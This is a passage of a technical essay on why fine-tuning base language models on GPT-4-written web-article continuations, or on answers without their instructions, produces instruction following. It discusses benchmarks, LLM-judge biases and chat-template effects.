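# Why fine-tuning on web-text continuations makes base models follow instructions

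## What changes when a base model starts to answer

A large language model begins as a base model, a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast collection of text. This pretraining teaches the model a lot about the world, but a base model makes a poor assistant because it continues a user's text when the user wanted a reply. Developers usually fix this with instruction tuning, where they train the base model further on instructions paired with good responses. Instruction tuning is one kind of fine-tuning, which means further training on a much smaller dataset.

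Xie, Syu and Lee (2024), in *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, got a similar effect from data with almost no instructions. They cut web articles in two, had an instruction-tuned model such as GPT-4 write a new second half for each, and fine-tuned base models on the result. The base models began to follow instructions, but the same training on the original articles did not have this effect. Xie and colleagues could not explain why. An explanation has to separate what the pretrained model already contained from what the fine-tuning taught it.

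### One request, two continuations

Given the request "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", a base model may well continue with "Give me a recipe for cake", an example from *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024). An instruction-tuned model starts with something like "Tiramisu is made by" and goes on to the ingredients. The base model's continuation is not a mistake by the standard of its training, because a line like this one can easily appear on the web in a list of similar lines.

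*Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the OpenAI post that introduced InstructGPT, compares it with GPT-3, the base model from which it was fine-tuned. In one example, both models were asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 produced four more requests, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution, while InstructGPT gave a simple account of people going to the moon. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described GPT-3 as "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage".

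A base model can also fail to answer a request in ways other than producing more requests. Xie and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B, a base model from Meta, about a server's error message. The output read like the rest of a forum post, describing the poster's machine and a user who could not log in, and then repeated one sentence until the model reached its length limit. Researchers who need usable answers from a base model still tend to put worked examples before the question. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, a 2026 paper on sampling, uses three, explaining that base models do not reliably follow an instruction without examples.

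### What the training optimises

Pretraining minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted a text. For a text made of the tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the loss is

−log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, in view of all the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token that had a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token that had a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training nudges the network's parameters so that the sum falls. Nothing in it distinguishes an answer from any other likely continuation.

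Instruction tuning minimises

−log p(response | instruction)

averaged over all the pairs in the dataset. The logarithm again breaks up into one term per token, each conditioned on the instruction and on the part of the response already written, so this is still next-token prediction. The texts are different, and the instruction's own tokens do not count towards the loss: the model gets no practice in writing requests. Hewitt and colleagues describe two lessons that such training might hold. One is that the instruction is there to be carried out, where a base model would treat it as a pattern to extend. The other is that strings like the response are the desirable ones to produce.

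In practice the model also needs a signal for where the user's text stops and its own begins. A chat template provides this with fixed tags. The format that Hewitt and colleagues use consists of a start marker, a user tag, the instruction, an assistant tag, the response and an end marker, in that order. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* shows that two models built from the same Mistral-7B base use different tags, and warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. If the assistant tag is missing, even a chat model may continue the user's message.

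So the template itself affects instruction following. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that initially training instruction-tuned models on plain sentences without the template strongly degraded their instruction following. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, cites studies that place much of what chat tuning adds at the template's tokens. Hewitt and colleagues' conclusions held when they replaced the tags with a meaningless A and B, which suggests that the word "assistant" in the tag does not explain the effect by itself.

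The end-of-text token stops the output. In a blog post on the paper, Hewitt observes that pretrained models "tend to go on and on" because this token does not become the most probable one nearly early enough. A base model might write a sound recipe for tiramisu, then a second version of it, then a string of invented comments. It would look unable to follow instructions, but part of the problem would simply be that it didn't stop after the first recipe.

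### Three senses of "pretrained knowledge"

People often explain results like these by "knowledge" from pretraining, a word that covers at least three things. The first is facts, such as that tiramisu contains mascarpone and coffee. The second is skills, such as ordering the steps of a recipe or scaling it up for twelve guests. The third is the instruction-response mapping, the ability to tell that a particular request calls for a tiramisu recipe rather than a soup recipe or a history of Italian desserts.

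A model can have the first two and still give bad answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked the base model LLaMA-13B a question about central banking. It correctly linked bond purchases to a larger money supply. When then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, it gave a numbered list with the money supply in every item. Zheng and colleagues add that standard knowledge tests could not effectively distinguish base models from their tuned versions, although users strongly preferred the tuned ones.

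The mapping is harder to observe, since a base model may have it and never show it. Hewitt and colleagues test for it by asking whether

p(response | instruction) > p(other response | instruction)

where the other response is a good answer to some different, randomly chosen instruction. Base models met this condition about as often as instruction-tuned ones. After the tiramisu request, then, the right recipe can be far more probable than a paragraph on tax law while "Give me a recipe for cake" is more probable than either. The test is a lenient one. Two random instructions rarely share a subject, so a model could often pass by matching topics, with no grasp of what the request asks for.

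### Five candidate explanations

Why would fine-tuning on half-finished web articles with machine-written endings turn a base model into something like an assistant? We call the model that wrote the endings the teacher.

- Elicitation: the pretrained model already has the ability to answer requests, and fine-tuning brings it out. OpenAI took this view of InstructGPT in 2022, when it wrote that the training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had.
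- Learning of response format: fine-tuning teaches the features of an answer that do not depend on the question, such as register, layout, length, lack of repetition and a proper ending. Once text of that shape is probable, the pretrained model supplies the content.
- Transfer of habits from the teacher: GPT-4 went through instruction tuning itself, and its prose may carry traces of that even when it is finishing a news story. The base model would then pick up an assistant's habits second-hand.
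- Hidden instructions: some of the continuations may contain requests with answers, or the pretraining corpus may have contained many of them. Hewitt and colleagues note that developers increasingly include instruction data in pretraining, which would make results of this kind less surprising.
- A measurement artefact: the benchmarks may reward length or a GPT-4-like style, so that scores rise while the model follows instructions little better than before. Xie and colleagues themselves call for expert evaluation to settle whether their gains are genuine or stylistic mimicry.

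Some of these explanations are compatible. Elicitation is a claim about where the ability comes from, and format learning is a claim about what the training changes, so both can be true of the same model. Pretraining would supply the recipe and its link to the request, and fine-tuning would supply the habit of writing one well-ordered answer and then stopping. But elicitation is incompatible with the claim that fine-tuning builds the instruction-response mapping from nothing.

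The other three explanations relate to these two in different ways. The habits a model learns from a teacher could be mostly response format. Instruction-like text in the pretraining corpus would explain how the model acquired the ability that fine-tuning elicits, whereas instructions in the fine-tuning data would mean that the experiment was ordinary instruction tuning. The measurement-artefact explanation differs from the rest because it casts doubt on how much there is to explain.

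### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Before anyone ran the web-text experiment, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) had combined elicitation and format learning in the superficial alignment hypothesis, which they proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their word for the tuning that comes afterwards, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". In plainer terms, a base model can produce many kinds of text, and tuning picks out the kind that suits a conversation with a user.

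If tuning does so little, a small set of examples should be enough. The researchers tested this with LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that they fine-tuned on 1,000 prompt-response pairs. They took 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing instruction dataset. They chose varied prompts but kept the responses similar in style. They also ended each turn with a new special token, because the existing end token might have acquired a meaning in pretraining.

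Crowd workers then compared answers to 300 test prompts. They tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, and rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Of 50 answers examined more closely, 44 met their prompt's requirements.

That was strong evidence for the corollary and weaker evidence for the hypothesis. Each of LIMA's thousand training pairs shows the model which response belongs to which instruction, so the paper cannot separate learning a format from learning the mapping. One of its ablations, experiments that change a single ingredient, is also hard to explain by format alone. Using a smaller model, Zhou and colleagues compared training on 2,000 good answers to varied Stack Exchange questions with training on 2,000 good wikiHow articles, whose titles are much alike. The model trained on the varied questions did clearly better,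 but the variety of the prompts should matter little if only format mattered. Zhou and colleagues concede that the two websites also differ in other ways.

Critics have mostly objected to the hypothesis's wording. A forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, called it vague and complained that the LIMA results included no benchmark tests. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the dispute to the undefined terms "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats", and replaces them with a measure of information. Without definitions, some critics took the hypothesis to predict that performance levels off after very little tuning. They found that on many tasks it does not, and judged the hypothesis incomplete.

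The hypothesis is still influential, and the evidence has become more specific. Laubrock compared six base models with their tuned versions on whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Both before and after tuning, the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but their answers did not, and on average tuning made the answers worse. Tuning mainly changed how the internal states led to answers. This largely fits the hypothesis, but in the two models whose training Laubrock could follow stage by stage, the weights responsible for the change were in the early layers. "Superficial" therefore cannot mean that tuning affects only the last steps of the computation.

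### How researchers score instruction following

Four benchmarks recur in this literature, and three of them use an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers.

MT-Bench, by Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. The second turn builds on the first. For instance, the user asks for a travel post about Hawaii, then asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, 2024). GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline model's answer, and the score is a win rate, where 50% means equal quality. Hewitt and colleagues use an instruction-tuned version of the base model under study as the baseline, which makes their percentages easy to interpret.

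Arena-Hard works in a similar way but with harder prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) selected 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4 twice, reversing the order the second time.

LLM judges are useful but biased. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. But when they showed it two similar answers and then swapped their order, it gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. Length is a larger problem. Dubois and colleagues found that the same model's AlpacaEval win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. Their correction for length narrowed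 that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Length bias also makes it harder to interpret *Long Is More for Alignment*, in which Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses and, according to LLM judges, outdid LIMA's careful selection.

Zheng and colleagues also saw signs that GPT-4 favours its own answers, though they had too little data to be sure. This is a concern for the web-text experiment because GPT-4 models both wrote the training text and graded the models trained on it.

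IFEval avoids the problem by not using a judge. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2023) presents 541 prompts built around 25 types of instruction that a simple program can check, such as using no commas, answering in more than 400 words or putting the whole output in JSON format. The program does not assess the quality of the answer. IFBench, a newer and harder benchmark of the same kind, has 58 types of constraint.

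*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that small, well-chosen datasets improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality but not on IFEval, where training on the full dataset still scored higher. We would expect this difference if much of the gain were in response format. A format is by definition the same for every question, so learning one would not be enough to meet IFEval's constraints, which change from prompt to prompt. For example, a tidy, confident answer still fails a prompt that forbids commas if it contains any.

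## Web text finished by GPT-4 as training data

Xie and colleagues took 80,000 articles from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and cut each one at a random point. They gave the first part to the teacher model, which was GPT-4 Turbo in the main experiment, and replaced the second part with its output. The teacher received only the unfinished text, with no instruction to continue it. They set its temperature to 0, so it chose the most probable token at every step.

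A random cut usually falls in the middle of a sentence. For example, a local news story might break off after "The council voted on Tuesday to close the", and GPT-4 Turbo would continue with "library", some reasons for the vote and perhaps a quotation from an unhappy resident. Such a text doesn't show anyone giving or following an instruction.

The base model then learned to predict the continuation. Its loss was

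−log p(continuation | opening)

which is the loss of instruction tuning with the opening of an article in place of the instruction. No chat tags separated the two parts, and the end-of-text token closed each continuation. Mechanically, this is instruction tuning on examples that contain no instructions.

Xie and colleagues trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's own weights and trains a much smaller set of added weights, called the adapter. If W is one of the frozen matrices, the tuned model uses W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices that together contain far fewer numbers than W. Training ran for three epochs, or passes through the data. With 256 examples per update, as in their published settings, three passes through 80,000 examples take about 940 updates.

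### The main comparison

As a control, the researchers fine-tuned the same base models on the untouched articles, where the original author's words follow the opening. These are the MT-Bench scores, on the scale from 1 to 10:

| Base model | Untuned | After untouched articles | After GPT-4 Turbo's continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.73 | 3.57 | 7.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.88 | 3.82 | 5.12 |

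Fine-tuning on GPT-4 Turbo's continuations nearly doubled Mistral-7B's score, while fine-tuning on the original text lowered it slightly. Neither extra training on web text nor practice in predicting the second half of an article from the first therefore makes a base model answer questions. Both runs used the same articles, so the difference must come from who wrote the continuations.

Untouched articles also teach a model to stop, but where a web article would end, which may be much later than a good answer would. A model trained on them could still reach the length limit on most MT-Bench questions.

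Fine-tuning on the untouched articles should also have little effect, whatever the mechanism, because a base model has seen an enormous amount of such text in pretraining and 80,000 more pages teach it almost nothing new. GPT-4 Turbo's prose differs from the average web page in many ways. It is cleaner, more even in tone and more likely to reach a proper conclusion. The control shows that something in the machine-written text matters, but it doesn't isolate which of these differences is responsible. Carefully edited human prose would have made a more informative comparison.

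The same data raised Mistral-7B by 3.56 points and Llama-2-7B by only 1.24, although the two models have about the same number of parameters and nearly the same untuned score. Much of the effect must therefore depend on what each model learned in pretraining. This is expected if fine-tuning elicits an ability the model already has, and harder to explain if the continuations themselves teach a model how to answer.

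### Different teachers and amounts of data

Llama-2-7B scored higher when fine-tuned on continuations by weaker teachers than on the untouched articles, but lower than when fine-tuned on continuations by GPT-4 Turbo. Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,000 continuations from each of three Claude 3 models from Anthropic. It scored 6.12 with Haiku, 6.30 with Sonnet and 6.22 with Opus, compared with 6.28 with 1,000 continuations from GPT-4 Turbo and 3.83 with 1,000 untouched articles.

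The effect is therefore not limited to OpenAI's models. It also did not grow with the teacher's ability in this comparison, where Opus was the most capable of the three Claude models and Haiku the least. However, all four teachers had been instruction-tuned, so the comparison does not show whether their prose works because it is good or because a chat model wrote it.

With 1,000 training examples, Mistral-7B scored 6.28, about seven tenths of the way from the untuned model's score to that of the version trained on 80,000 continuations. A thousand continuations of news stories can hardly teach a model to write a travel post, debug a program and solve a word problem, so it must have had nearly all of those abilities already.

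It is less clear what the other 79,000 examples add. Xie and colleagues' curve for Mistral-7B rises steeply up to 10,000 examples, dips slightly between 10,000 and 20,000, jumps at 40,000, and has not levelled off by 80,000. The dip and the jump may be noise, since the researchers acknowledge that they did not report the number of runs behind each result or test differences for statistical significance.

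On Arena-Hard, where the score is a win rate against GPT-4's answers, more data made a much larger difference. Llama-3-8B reached 9.43% after training on 80,000 continuations from GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers could not afford to use GPT-4 Turbo for a bigger dataset, so they switched to the cheaper GPT-4o mini. The score was 12.6% with 80,000 of its continuations and 33.28% with 300,000. A few examples are therefore not enough to produce the full effect. The additional data either teach the model something more or bring its answers steadily closer to a style that the judge rewards.

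Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions with machine-written answers, is a natural baseline for these numbers. If a base model learned no more from GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's instructions than from GPT-4's endings to news stories, the instructions would contribute very little. Xie and colleagues say this comparison needs further study. They report more detail on Magpie, a set of 300,000 conversations from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The Magpie results are relevant to how strictly the tuned models follow instructions.

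### Knowledge and strict compliance

Fine-tuning on the continuations hardly changed scores on knowledge tests, which should have risen if the continuations had added knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that ranges from elementary mathematics to law, Llama-2-7B went from 46.87 to 46.75 and Mistral-7B from 64.16 to 63.21. On GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems, Llama-2-7B went from 14.48 to 14.03 and Mistral-7B from 37.83 to 36.32. In both tests, each question comes after five worked examples that demonstrate the kind of output required, and with these examples the untuned models did as well as the tuned ones.

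The exception was TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats falsehoods that are common online. Mistral-7B's score rose from 42.15 to 54.60, and Llama-2-7B's rose from 38.76 to 48.63. This version of the test uses no LLM judge, so a judge's preferences cannot explain the gains. A plausible explanation is that a base model imitates the web as a whole, including its myths, and fine-tuning on the continuations shifts it towards the more careful text it could already produce.

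*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) found a similar split in ordinary instruction tuning. It tested how well OLMo 2, a family of open models, tracks things in a story. Instruction tuning raised accuracy on explicit questions by as much as 52.4 percentage points. It did not improve accuracy on an implicit version of the task, where the one-billion-parameter model fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. The tuned models had become better at answering questions about what they tracked, but not at the tracking itself.

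Good general answers did not go together with strict compliance. Xie and colleagues compared several versions of Llama-3-8B on Arena-Hard and on IFEval, where a program checks requirements such as a word limit:

| Training of Llama-3-8B | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | IFEval accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 continuations | 33.28 | 36.01 |
| 300,000 Magpie conversations | 20.6 | 38.56 |
| Magpie, then training on preferences | 32.4 | 41.18 |
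| Meta's own Instruct version | 20.6 | 76.08 |

The model trained on continuations gives better answers than Meta's Instruct model, according to Arena-Hard's judge, but it meets less than half as many of IFEval's requirements.

Training on Magpie, which consists entirely of requests and answers, brought Llama-3-8B only to 38.56, so these results don't show that strict compliance requires instructions in the training data. Meta's model gets its score from something both datasets lack, perhaps the number and variety of its examples. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* suggests that performance on IFEval depends more on the breadth of the data than on their quality, which is consistent with this explanation. The comparison is also uneven, since the Magpie models had full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and the continuation model had LoRA. It also leaves out the untuned Llama-3-8B.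 Some answers meet a requirement by accident, so without that baseline one cannot tell how much of the 36.01 is due to the training.

### The search for hidden instructions

To check whether the continuations contained hidden instructions, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o 2,000 examples from each dataset. They asked it whether each text looked like instruction-tuning data, typically a command followed by a response, and separately whether the text contained any dialogue.

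| Dataset | Instructional (%) | Conversational (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched articles | 0.45 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's continuations | 0.7 | 8.3 |
| Claude 3 continuations (three teachers) | 0.9 to 1.1 | 7.45 to 8.9 |
| Articles written by GPT-4o on request | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Alpaca | 99.3 | 1.4 |

A rate of 0.7% would amount to about 560 of the 80,000 examples. LIMA became a respectable assistant with only 1,000 instruction-response pairs, so the low rate alone doesn't show whether these examples were too few to matter. The rate is also imprecise, because it comes from 14 texts in a sample of 2,000. From sampling error alone, the true number in the full dataset could plausibly be anywhere between about 300 and 940.

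Some of the 14 flagged continuations are probably false positives. GPT-4o also flagged 0.5% of the articles it had written on request, which the researchers assume contain no instructional material. If the same error rate applies to the continuations, the true figure could be closer to 160 in 80,000. The untouched articles are an even better check, because they had nearly as many flagged texts and considerably more dialogue but did not improve the base models at all.

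More direct evidence comes from the runs with 1,000 examples. Xie and colleagues filtered out instructional and conversational texts and trained Mistral-7B again:

| Source of the 1,000 texts | MT-Bench before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched articles | 3.83 | 3.74 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 6.26 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.12 | 6.20 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 6.30 | 6.26 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.22 | 6.27 |

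Filtering out instructional texts changed the scores by less than 0.1 in either direction. At a rate of 0.7%, a thousand continuations would include about seven such texts, which are unlikely to account for Mistral-7B's rise from 3.73 to 6.28.

A second filter targeted a likelier source of assistant-like behaviour. Because nobody had asked GPT-4 Turbo to continue the articles, it sometimes summarised the text or guessed what the user wanted instead. Such examples resemble a conversation in which one party supplies a text and the other gives a helpful reply. To filter them out, the researchers removed outputs that began with a capital letter, unless the original article also had a capital at that point. The articles had been cut in mid-sentence, so a true continuation would normally begin in lower case, and a capital suggests that the model started afresh.

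This rule removed about 7,000 of the 80,000 examples. Mistral-7B scored 7.31 when trained on the remaining 73,000, compared with 7.29 when trained on all 80,000. The rule is crude and misses every reply that follows a cut just before a capital letter. But if assistant-like replies had been responsible for the effect, removing most of them should have lowered the score.

GPT-4o looked for texts that resemble instruction data, so both filters miss plenty of ordinary prose that has the same underlying structure without the resemblance. For example, an article may open by asking why bread prices have risen and then explain why. No filter could remove such prose without removing most explanatory writing. But the untouched articles also have this structure, with a human author supplying the explanation, so the structure alone cannot produce the effect.

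The filtering shows that the model's ability to perform well did not come from instructions hidden in the continuations. Xie and colleagues conclude that language models have an intrinsic ability to perform well without explicit instruction data. This does not follow, because the model could have absorbed something from GPT-4 Turbo's prose that no search for instructions would find.

### One question before and after tuning

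The paper includes several answers that Llama-3-8B gave before and after fine-tuning. In one question, the model has to solve 5x² + 3x² = 8 and then give the value of x if x is the length of a line segment.

The untuned model repeated the question and began a lesson on solving quadratic equations by factoring. It factored 5x² + 3x² as (5x + 3)(x + 3), which actually equals 5x² + 18x + 9, and got −3/5 and −3. For the line segment, it used the Pythagorean theorem, which does not apply to the problem, and got the square root of 55. After fine-tuning, the model added the two terms to get 8x² = 8, found x = 1 or −1, rejected −1 because a length cannot be negative, and answered 1 unit.

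The untuned model seems to have been writing a page of a textbook. Textbook pages on quadratic equations often teach factoring, and after announcing that method, the model applied it to an equation that did not call for it. The tuned model seems to have been writing an answer, and the shortest way to reach one was to add the terms. Changing the kind of text a model produces can therefore change whether the content is right. The tuned model is unlikely to have learned algebra from web articles, at least if Llama-3-8B behaved like the two older models, whose scores on the GSM8K word problems fell slightly.

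The other examples show that untuned models fail in different ways. The untuned Llama-3-8B produced nothing when asked whether one could build a chatbot that answers questions from spreadsheets and PDF files. When asked to design workshops for a website launch, it invented an environmentally friendly toothbrush, described the meeting room and then repeated a paragraph about the facilitator until it reached the length limit. Fine-tuning therefore had to make the end-of-text token less probable at the start of an answer and more probable at the end.

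The tuned answers also share a layout. When asked about the server's error message, the tuned model gave five possible causes in a numbered list with bold headings, followed by seven steps to try. Lists like this are typical of chat models and unusual in news stories. The model must have learned to write them from occasional formatting in the continuations or from its own pretraining, but the printed answers aren't enough to tell which.

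### Gains in models that already follow instructions

Xie and colleagues did not limit themselves to base models. They also fine-tuned Meta's Instruct models on the 80,000 continuations. In a further variant, they trained an adapter on the base model and then added it to the Instruct model. LoRA makes this possible because the adapter is a separate sum. Training produces BA next to the base model's weights, and since the Instruct model has matrices of the same shape, one can compute W + BA with the Instruct model's W instead. These are the win rates on Arena-Hard:

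| Model | Llama-3-8B (%) | Llama-3-70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base, tuned on continuations | 9.43 | 41.3 |
| Instruct, as released | 20.6 | 46.6 |
| Instruct, tuned on continuations | 24.36 | 57.0 |
| Instruct plus the base model's adapter | 29.05 | 49.6 |

The score of 57.0 was higher than the 55.7 of the newer Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The base models tuned on the same 80,000 continuations scored lower than their Instruct counterparts. The researchers describe the tuned Mistral-7B as a modest improvement over Mistral's own Instruct model, but by their figures it scored 10.0 and the Instruct model scored 12.57.

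These results make the whole experiment harder to interpret. An Instruct model already answers requests, so when continuation data raise its score, they must be adding something else, perhaps better answers, longer answers, or a style closer to GPT-4's. The same data presumably do this for base models too, so part of their gain would not come from learning to follow instructions.

The adapter trained on the base model also worked when transplanted to the Instruct model, and with the 8B model it worked better than training the Instruct model directly. This suggests that the adapter's main effect was not to switch on the ability to respond to requests, since the Instruct model already had that ability.

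### When the judge is related to the teacher

Besides favouring its own text, a GPT-4 judge might favour text from any model that learned from it or from a closely related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this bias. They had three teacher models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned base models on each teacher's answers. They then used the teachers as judges and calculated how far each favoured its own student.

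When GPT-4o and Gemini served as teachers and judges of Mistral-7B, the bias was 23.6%. This means roughly that a student with an average win rate of 50% across the two judges got about 62% from its own teacher. The bias was 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the teacher's series, such as GPT-4 Turbo for students of GPT-4o, which is the closest match to the web-text experiment. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the bias was practically zero. Much of the bias came from style. In a later test, the bias between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style and keep their content.

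Bias of this kind probably inflates the scores of models trained on GPT-4 Turbo's continuations, but the Claude results limit how much it can explain. If the GPT-4 judge strongly favored text from related models, it should have given lower scores to the models trained on Claude's continuations. Those models averaged 6.21, against 6.28 for the model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's, a gap no larger than the changes that filtering produced. This comparison can't rule out a general preference for the prose of chat models, which would have helped all four models equally.

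Answer length can also badly distort results, as one of the Magpie runs shows. When Xie and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama-3-8B on the Magpie conversations, the model's answers on Arena-Hard ran past the token limit. The judge still gave it a win rate of 50.2%, well above every other 8B model in the study, and the researchers discarded the figure as unrealistic.

Failure to stop can thus raise or lower a score. The judge seems to have rewarded long answers when their content was good, but an untuned model that repeats one sentence for a thousand tokens presumably gets a low score. If so, part of the rise from 3.57 to 7.29 could come from stopping the repetition. A simple test would be to truncate the base model's output after its first complete answer and have the judge grade that.

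### Untuned scores and chat templates

The untuned models' scores are the least reliable numbers in the study. On MT-Bench, the untuned Llama-3-8B scored 5.5 and the untuned Llama-3-70B only 2.71, although the larger model is better by any ordinary standard and was far ahead on Arena-Hard after fine-tuning on continuations. The most likely cause is how the questions were formatted.

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama 3's chat template. Two special tokens enclose the role name at the start of each message, a third marks the end of the message, and a fourth ends the whole text. The base model has these tokens in its vocabulary, but it was trained little or not at all on the ones that structure a conversation. *Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding*, a user's repaired copy of the model, reports that the weights for these tokens are zero in the base model and replaces them with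 the average of all other tokens' weights. *Meta Llama 3 8B InitializedEmbeds*, another repaired copy, takes the weights from the Instruct version and is said to produce "less glossolalia" when the model processes the tags.

Untrained tokens of this kind are common. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a survey of tokens that appear rarely or never in a model's training data, found them in many model families and explains that developers typically include them deliberately so they can fine-tune a model later without changing its vocabulary. But these tokens make a base model hard to test. If the test wraps a question in such tags, the model's score partly reflects how well it handles symbols it hasn't learned. Two base models may differ greatly in this, and using a different template for each would distort the comparison further.

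For Mistral-7B, the gap between the two tuned models (3.57 and 7.29) is better evidence than the gap between the untuned model (3.73) and the higher-scoring tuned one. The tuned models had the same amount of training and presumably answered in the same format, whereas the untuned model may have scored badly for reasons unrelated to its abilities. Formatting could still affect the comparison between the tuned models, because training on a chat model's continuations might make a base model more robust to odd formatting than training on web articles does.

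In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 24*, Thomas (2025) tested Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has less than a tenth of Mistral-7B's parameters, with a prompt laid out as a conversation between a user and a bot. Asked about the difference between reality and fiction, the model gave a usable definition of each. Thomas adds that the model's documentation mentions no instruction training. One blogger's test is only an illustration, but a base model that answers when the prompt looks like a conversation would have less to gain from fine-tuning than its score with unfamiliar tags suggests.

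Xie and colleagues released their study on 27 August 2024 and do not appear to have revised it. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on base models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest independent result came a month later, when Hewitt and colleagues got models to follow instructions by training them on answers alone. Repeating the experiment on current models would require a careful baseline, since a recent base model may answer many of the questions before fine-tuning.

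## Training on answers with the instructions removed

Xie and colleagues replaced the instructions in the training data with the openings of articles. Each continuation still followed other text, so the base model could have learned that its output should depend on the text before it. Response tuning removes the preceding text too. Researchers fine-tune a base model on good answers alone, then test it on ordinary instructions.

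If fine-tuning has to teach a base model which response belongs to which instruction, response tuning should fail. The model would learn to write text that looks like an answer, such as a recipe or a paragraph of tax advice, but has little to do with the question.

### Answers without questions

Hewitt and colleagues took the loss of instruction tuning and replaced every instruction with an empty string, which gives

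−log p(response | empty string)

averaged over the dataset. They kept the chat template, so each training example consisted of a user tag with nothing after it, an assistant tag, the answer and the end-of-text token. In the test, the instruction went into the gap after the user tag, where the model had never seen any text during fine-tuning.

The training data were the responses from LIMA's 1,030 examples. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned two base models on them, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, and gave each an instruction-tuned twin that learned from the same responses with their instructions. They chose OLMo because its developers had not intentionally put instruction data into its pretraining. These are the AlpacaEval win rates against the instruction-tuned twin, corrected for length, where 50% would mean equal quality:

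| Base model | Untuned (%) | Response-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 43.3 |
| OLMo-7B | 4.7 | 43.7 |

The response-tuned figures are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.7 points. Including the instructions therefore helps somewhat, but most of the improvement comes without them. The models chose the most probable token at every step, so relevant answers had become their default output. However, the instruction-tuned twins were a modest baseline, since they were trained on only about a thousand pairs.

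Hewitt and colleagues checked whether the meaning of the tags "user" and "assistant" could have given the model information about instructions. When they replaced the tags with A and B, response-tuned Llama-2-7B still won 41.8% of the time.

The other concern was that some answers restate their question. A response that begins "Here are some common concerns about using tree planting projects to create carbon offsets" practically contains the instruction, so a model trained on it could learn to restate a request and then answer it. GPT-4 found 99 such responses in the dataset and rewrote them without the restatement. Response-tuned OLMo then won 43.3% of the time, almost the same as before. But the standard deviation rose to 5.3 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

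Rewriting an answer can't completely hide the question. For example, it's easy to guess the question from a list of the drawbacks of tree planting. But the model gets no practice in reading a request and then answering it, which instruction tuning would provide.

### How often the right answer already ranks higher

Hewitt and colleagues explain the result by the base models' ability to rank the right response above a good response to a random other instruction, which they call the response-ranking capability. They measured how often it held for pairs of examples from Alpaca:

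| Model | Untuned (%) | Instruction-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 80.4 | 77.4 |
| OLMo-7B | 74.5 | 74.3 |

A model that ignored the instruction would score 50%, since neither response would have an advantage on average. Both base models scored much higher, and instruction tuning did not improve their scores. The models had therefore already learned, during pretraining, whatever part of the instruction-response mapping this test measures.

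A failure rate of 20 to 25% is still high for such a lenient test. Response length may explain much of it, because each additional token lowers a response's probability. If the right response is a 300-word essay and the other is "Paris", a model will probably fail however well it represents the request. A fairer test would compare how much the instruction raises each response's probability, using the ratio p(response | instruction) / p(response).

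### Why ranking can be enough

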